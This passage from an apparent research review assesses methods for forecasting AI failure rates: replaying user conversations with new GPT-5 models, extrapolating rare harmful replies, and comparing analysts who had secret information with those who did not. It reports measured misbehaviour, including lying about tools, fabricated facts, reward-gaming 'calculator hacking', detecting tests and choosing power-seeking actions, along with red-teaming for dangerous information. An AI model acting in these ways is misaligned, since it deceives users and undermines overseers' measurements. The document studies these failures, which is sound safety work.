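Participants with a technical background were no better at identifying the dependencies than those without one. Those with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. People who were already familiar with reasoning text did no better than the 12 who weren't. With 37 technical and 31 non-technical participants, the study would probably have detected a large advantage but could have missed one of a few points. Nearly everyone also scored close to chance, which left little room for the groups to differ.

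This doesn't show whether AI safety researchers would do better. Levy and colleagues recruited people with university degrees, not people whose job is reading models' reasoning. The other experiments don't compare such experts with lay people either. Only two of Hong and Roth's 28 students said they knew the field of AI explanations in depth. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for machine learning expertise, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

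The apartment experiments are weak evidence that training matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the model's weakness by looking at its formula, while many participants who saw the same formula did not correct for it. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had built the model and were looking for a case where it would fail, whereas the participants priced one apartment after another. The difference could come from the task as much as from training. Someone who uses an explanation to search for failures may get more out of it than someone who reads it alongside each case.

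The four-group comparison of experts and lay people, with and without internal information, could test this. The groups with internal information would see the model's reasoning with the answer removed, and the control groups would see reasoning from an unrelated question. If both experts and lay people became more confident but not more accurate, as Hong and Roth's students nearly did, a developer would do better not to show forecasters the reasoning.

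## What forecasters gain from developers' logs, training data and model weights

A model's reasoning text is evidence about one answer at a time. Developers also have evidence that covers many answers: logs of what users ask, the new model itself before its release, the data they trained it on, and its weights (the numbers that determine its output). The clearest measurements of how much this evidence helps come from statistical forecasts, which use a count or an equation instead of human judgement. People with the same access should do at least as well, so these forecasts also provide a standard for judging human forecasts.

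### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's team forecast GPT-5.4's failures by having it continue real conversations users had with the older model, a method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. The researchers first run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. They then settle on a grading prompt for each kind of failure and count how often it occurs, which gives the forecast. After the release, they apply the same prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

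A random sample of logs contains risky requests in roughly the same proportion as real use, so forecasters don't have to guess how often users will make them. Replayed conversations also look natural to the model. On three measures of whether GPT-5.2 suspected or could detect a test, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The method assumes that users will keep making similar requests. It also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't capture how people may write differently once they get used to a new model. In early trials, replaying several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

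A simulation using replayed conversations correctly predicted that hate speech would rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it underestimated GPT-5.4's rate by more than a third. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced hate speech 14.3 times per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 produced it 25.1 times. The real rate then rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

### How accurate the simulation was

Williams and colleagues applied the method to 20 kinds of failure in three model releases, using about 1.3 million real conversations in all. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcome, but reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

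Across the 60 combinations of release and failure, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knows roughly which failures are common, such as that models make up facts more often than they praise extremists, will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the rule that every rate stays the same.

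Predicting changes in failure rates is harder. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's difficult prompts. Including smaller changes narrows the gap to 20 correct out of 27 for the simulation and 16 out of 27 for the difficult prompts.

Of the six wrong forecasts based on the prompts for the larger changes, three concerned extremism. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the forecast was no change. Without those three cases, forecasts based on the prompts were right in 7 out of 10 cases, and those based on the simulation in 9 out of 10. The only wrong forecast from the simulation was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where both methods pointed to a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

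The difficult prompts did especially badly on help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of them and GPT-5.4 failed on none. To turn such scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of failure:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the prompts) + β

The line for non-violent crime predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below the previous 13.2. GPT-5.4 had stopped failing on the known prompts without becoming much safer in ordinary use. This is a slightly unfair test of the prompts, since each line is based on only three earlier models. Someone who knew why GPT-5.4 did so well on the prompts might have given that result less weight.

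### Why assuming no change did as well

On average, the simulation was no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66 on the registered likelihood test), and this result depended largely on a few common failures. In the table, rates are per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the simulation's log loss minus the no-change rule's over the same number of replies, so a negative number means the simulation did better.

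| Failure | GPT-5.2 rate | Simulation | GPT-5.4 rate | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| The other 15 together | | | | +1.9 |

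The simulation did very well on tools but failed on fabricated facts, and the two results nearly cancel out. It would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded.

Forecasters might do better by combining the two forecasts. Averaging the simulated rate and the previous rate for each failure would have given a total loss about 47 units lower than the no-change rule, whereas the simulation alone gave a loss about 65 units higher. Most of the improvement from averaging comes from one failure, lying about tools, and the calculation uses outcomes that were unknown at the time of the forecast, so averaging needs to be tested on the next release. An expert who could tell when to trust each forecast could have done much better than either.

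The researchers' analysis of their errors suggests that such an expert would need to know how the simulated environment differed from the live product. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. Since the model and the users' requests were the same, any difference had to come from the simulated environment. That environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the environment generated replies through different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. An engineer who knew about that difference would have had good reason to doubt the forecast for calculator hacking, which depends on how the model uses its browser.

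The forecasts that the team registered on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release, didn't clearly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The team then made the simulation more realistic without looking at the outcomes. After corrections to the inputs, the p-value against the difficult prompts was 0.047. The later forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, but anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the earlier ones.

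Simulation is harder when a model does long tasks with tools, because its next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage being forecast. OpenAI therefore tried having a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

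A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about chance. That is good evidence that detailed logs make a simulation more realistic. Williams and colleagues also used the method to forecast failure rates for GPT-5.5, but they don't report how accurate those forecasts were.

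### What an outsider loses

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, and the public ones in WildChat gave less accurate forecasts. If the real rate is 200 per 100,000, a forecast with the average error would be about 114 or 350 using private data (off by a factor of 1.75) and about 82 or 488 using WildChat (a factor of 2.44). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

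This comparison comes closest to measuring the value of inside access, though two other differences affect the result. WildChat is older as well as public, and people used chatbots differently in 2023, so a recent public collection might close much of the gap. The outsider in this comparison could also run the new model, whereas real outsiders usually have no access to it, and so can't simulate anything, until release day.

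If a developer published its current failure rates, outside forecasters could predict that the rates will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, predicting no change was as accurate on average as the full simulation. Publishing these 20 rates with each release would give them a good starting point with almost no loss of privacy for users, but forecasters would still miss failures that suddenly become more common.

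Access to hidden reasoning may matter less. OpenAI's grader normally reads the model's reasoning when it looks for deception and similar failures. When the researchers removed the reasoning in the WildChat test, the average error for these failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). The effect probably depends on the failure. A reader doesn't need the reasoning to spot a model's claim to have met someone in person, but does need it to identify a fabricated fact, which OpenAI defines as one that the model's reasoning indicates is untrue.

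All these results come from OpenAI's study of its own models, with its own list of failures and GPT-5 as the grader. The registered plan and the publication of unflattering results are reasons to trust the comparison between forecasts and outcomes, but they don't protect against grader errors, because the same grader produced both numbers. If it misses half of all fabricated facts, a forecast of 100 and a measured rate of 100 will match even though the true rate is 200. To detect such an error, forecasters outside the company would need a sample of replies labelled by independent people.

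### Reading the training data

Training data could give a warning even earlier, before there is a new model to simulate, but forecasters have had trouble using it. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment did not predict it, although they had prepared the data, and the language models that Chen and colleagues tested also forecast poorly from training examples. The choice of dataset strongly affected the outcome, so the data must contain useful information that these forecasters failed to extract. The statistical model that beat the language models also used past failure rates and the target model's earlier behaviour, so a person who sees only the training data probably lacks important evidence.

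### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A simulation can only count failures that happen in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts rarer ones using each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful reply on a given attempt. A query that produced a harmless reply once may produce a harmful one on another attempt. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability in a large batch rises in a fairly regular way as the batch grows.

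The calculation first gives each query with elicitation probability *p* a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a riskier query. For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ is roughly a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, they set the share equal to 1/*n*:

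ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, so ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Converting the score back gives the forecast probability for the riskiest of *n* queries:

*p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The line through these two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −15.58. Each tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies −ln *p* by two-thirds.

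| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% |

If the same line described all the queries, asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would have about a 93% chance of producing no failures, while asking 100,000 queries of the same kind would produce about seven. A developer who looked only at the test replies would probably see no failures and might well forecast that there would be none.

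Anyone with a model's weights can calculate the probability of a particular reply in one pass through the model, even if that probability is one in a million. Someone who can only send queries would need about a million attempts to see that reply once. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They compared it with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. The errors below are average differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

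| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 (factor of 50) | 2.4 (factor of 250) |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability | 0.8 (factor of 6) | 3.7 (factor of 5,000) |
| Chance of at least one failure in the whole batch | 1.3 (factor of 20) | 2.5 (factor of 300) |

The log-normal method does badly because the shape of its curve is determined by ordinary queries, which contain little information about extreme ones. It also makes the more dangerous error, underestimating the probability for the riskiest query, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

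The tail method's average error, a factor of 50, is still very large, but a few bad misses account for much of it, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. Forecasts were more accurate when the tests were larger and when the probabilities being forecast were higher. When the researchers sampled whole replies and counted any that contained the key information, the average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 1.5. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

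The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, such as a health or sales adviser, and gave the model a choice between two actions, one of them bad, such as increasing its own power. They looked at cases where none of the instructions in the test had made the model more likely to choose the bad action than the other one. The tail method's forecast of the bad action's highest probability in the larger batch was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. The tests used short multiple-choice questions, so the results may be a poor guide to how a model acts when it has real tools.

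One of their experiments could easily be repeated with people. An automated red-teaming program had to choose whether to spend its budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. The tail forecasts picked the more successful option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the true difference between the options was more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Professional red-teamers make similar choices in their work, and testing them on the same 223 decisions would show whether their experience makes them more accurate than a straight line fitted to ten data points.

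All these tests drew the later queries from the same source as the earlier ones, and the later batch was at most a thousand times the size of the earlier one. Real attackers change their methods when something fails, and popular models answer billions of queries. The straight line could bend well before a model has answered that many, and forecasters cannot tell from this method when it will.

### Analysts with secret information

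Counting and extrapolation show what is in the data, but not how much it helps forecasters. The best-known comparison of forecasters with and without secret information comes from the US intelligence community. In November 2013, a *Washington Post* column reported that the top outside forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepts and other secrets. If that were right, a developer might do better to hire superforecasters without access to its internal data than to consult its own staff.

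The evidence for this claim is weaker than its fame suggests. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, trace the claim's numbers to a study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues. The study compared forecasts by Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, with an analysts' prediction market on a classified network, where participants bought and sold shares in possible events and the price served as the group's probability. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had resolved when the column appeared, so the column's figure must have come at least partly from another source.

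Good Judgment now acknowledges that the project's forecasters in that comparison weren't all superforecasters. Most were ordinary volunteers. The two groups also combined their forecasts differently. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) explain that the winning method gave more weight to people with a good record and then pushed the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. The analysts had only a thinly traded market. When the project's forecasters also used a market, they were about as accurate as the analysts, and a simple average of their forecasts was notably worse. This fits a statement from the project, quoted by AI Impacts, that superforecasters beat the project's own public market by about the same margin as the project beat the classified one.

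Goldstein and colleagues also picked the project's best method after seeing the results. This probably matters little, since they say several others came within 2% of it. A more serious problem is that nobody knows who traded in the classified market. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble for fun. He also suspects that analysts give secret information too much weight because it is secret.

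Outsiders without secret information were probably about as accurate as analysts with it when both groups used a prediction market. The information may still have helped the analysts, because the outsiders were paid and had volunteered for a forecasting contest, and these advantages may have made up for what they didn't know. To find out what secret information adds, researchers need to compare forecasts by the same people before and after they see it.

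*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared a classified prediction market with 41 intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports used phrases like "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were off by 0.302 on average and the reports' by 0.416.

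Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that this result depends heavily on the five readers. Readers who were better forecasters also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. Stastny and Lehner's own data support his doubts, since interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions with several readers. A developer's risk report that calls a failure "unlikely" would be just as hard to score.

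The readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report. According to Mandel, their average Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.150, while the market scored 0.188. Inside information may explain the improvement, but the forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, which could easily be chance, and no control group reconsidered the questions without a report.

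Stastny and Lehner found that in the 37 cases where readers moved away from what a report implied, the new forecast was better 32 times. When readers moved towards the report, the new forecast was better in only 72 of 153 cases. The researchers conclude that readers learned from the facts in the reports even when they rejected the forecasts. But the pattern may have a simpler explanation, because only 18 of the 99 events happened and the reports made many of them sound more likely than they were. Anyone who became more sceptical than the report would usually have improved their forecast.

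Few of the events happened, so giving the same answer to every question would have scored about as well as the forecasters did. Answering 0% every time, which anyone could have done, would have given a Brier score of about 0.18. That is slightly better than the market's score, although the market had several hundred regular traders with secret information. Answering 18%, roughly the share of events that occurred, would have given about 0.15, the same as the readers after they had seen the reports, though nobody knew that share beforehand. These comparisons are approximate because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader. The traders expected too many events to happen, and only four of the 15 events to which the market gave a chance of around 70% occurred. Safety staff who read alarming logs all day could make the same mistake, and would benefit from checking how often earlier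 warnings came true before giving a probability.

Inside information should help most when there is hardly any public evidence. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment admits that its forecasts add little in such cases, such as when a government bases a decision on classified data. There was also little public evidence of calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit of replayed conversations would have uncovered it. They ran this check afterwards, on one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about, so it is still unclear how often an audit would find something new.
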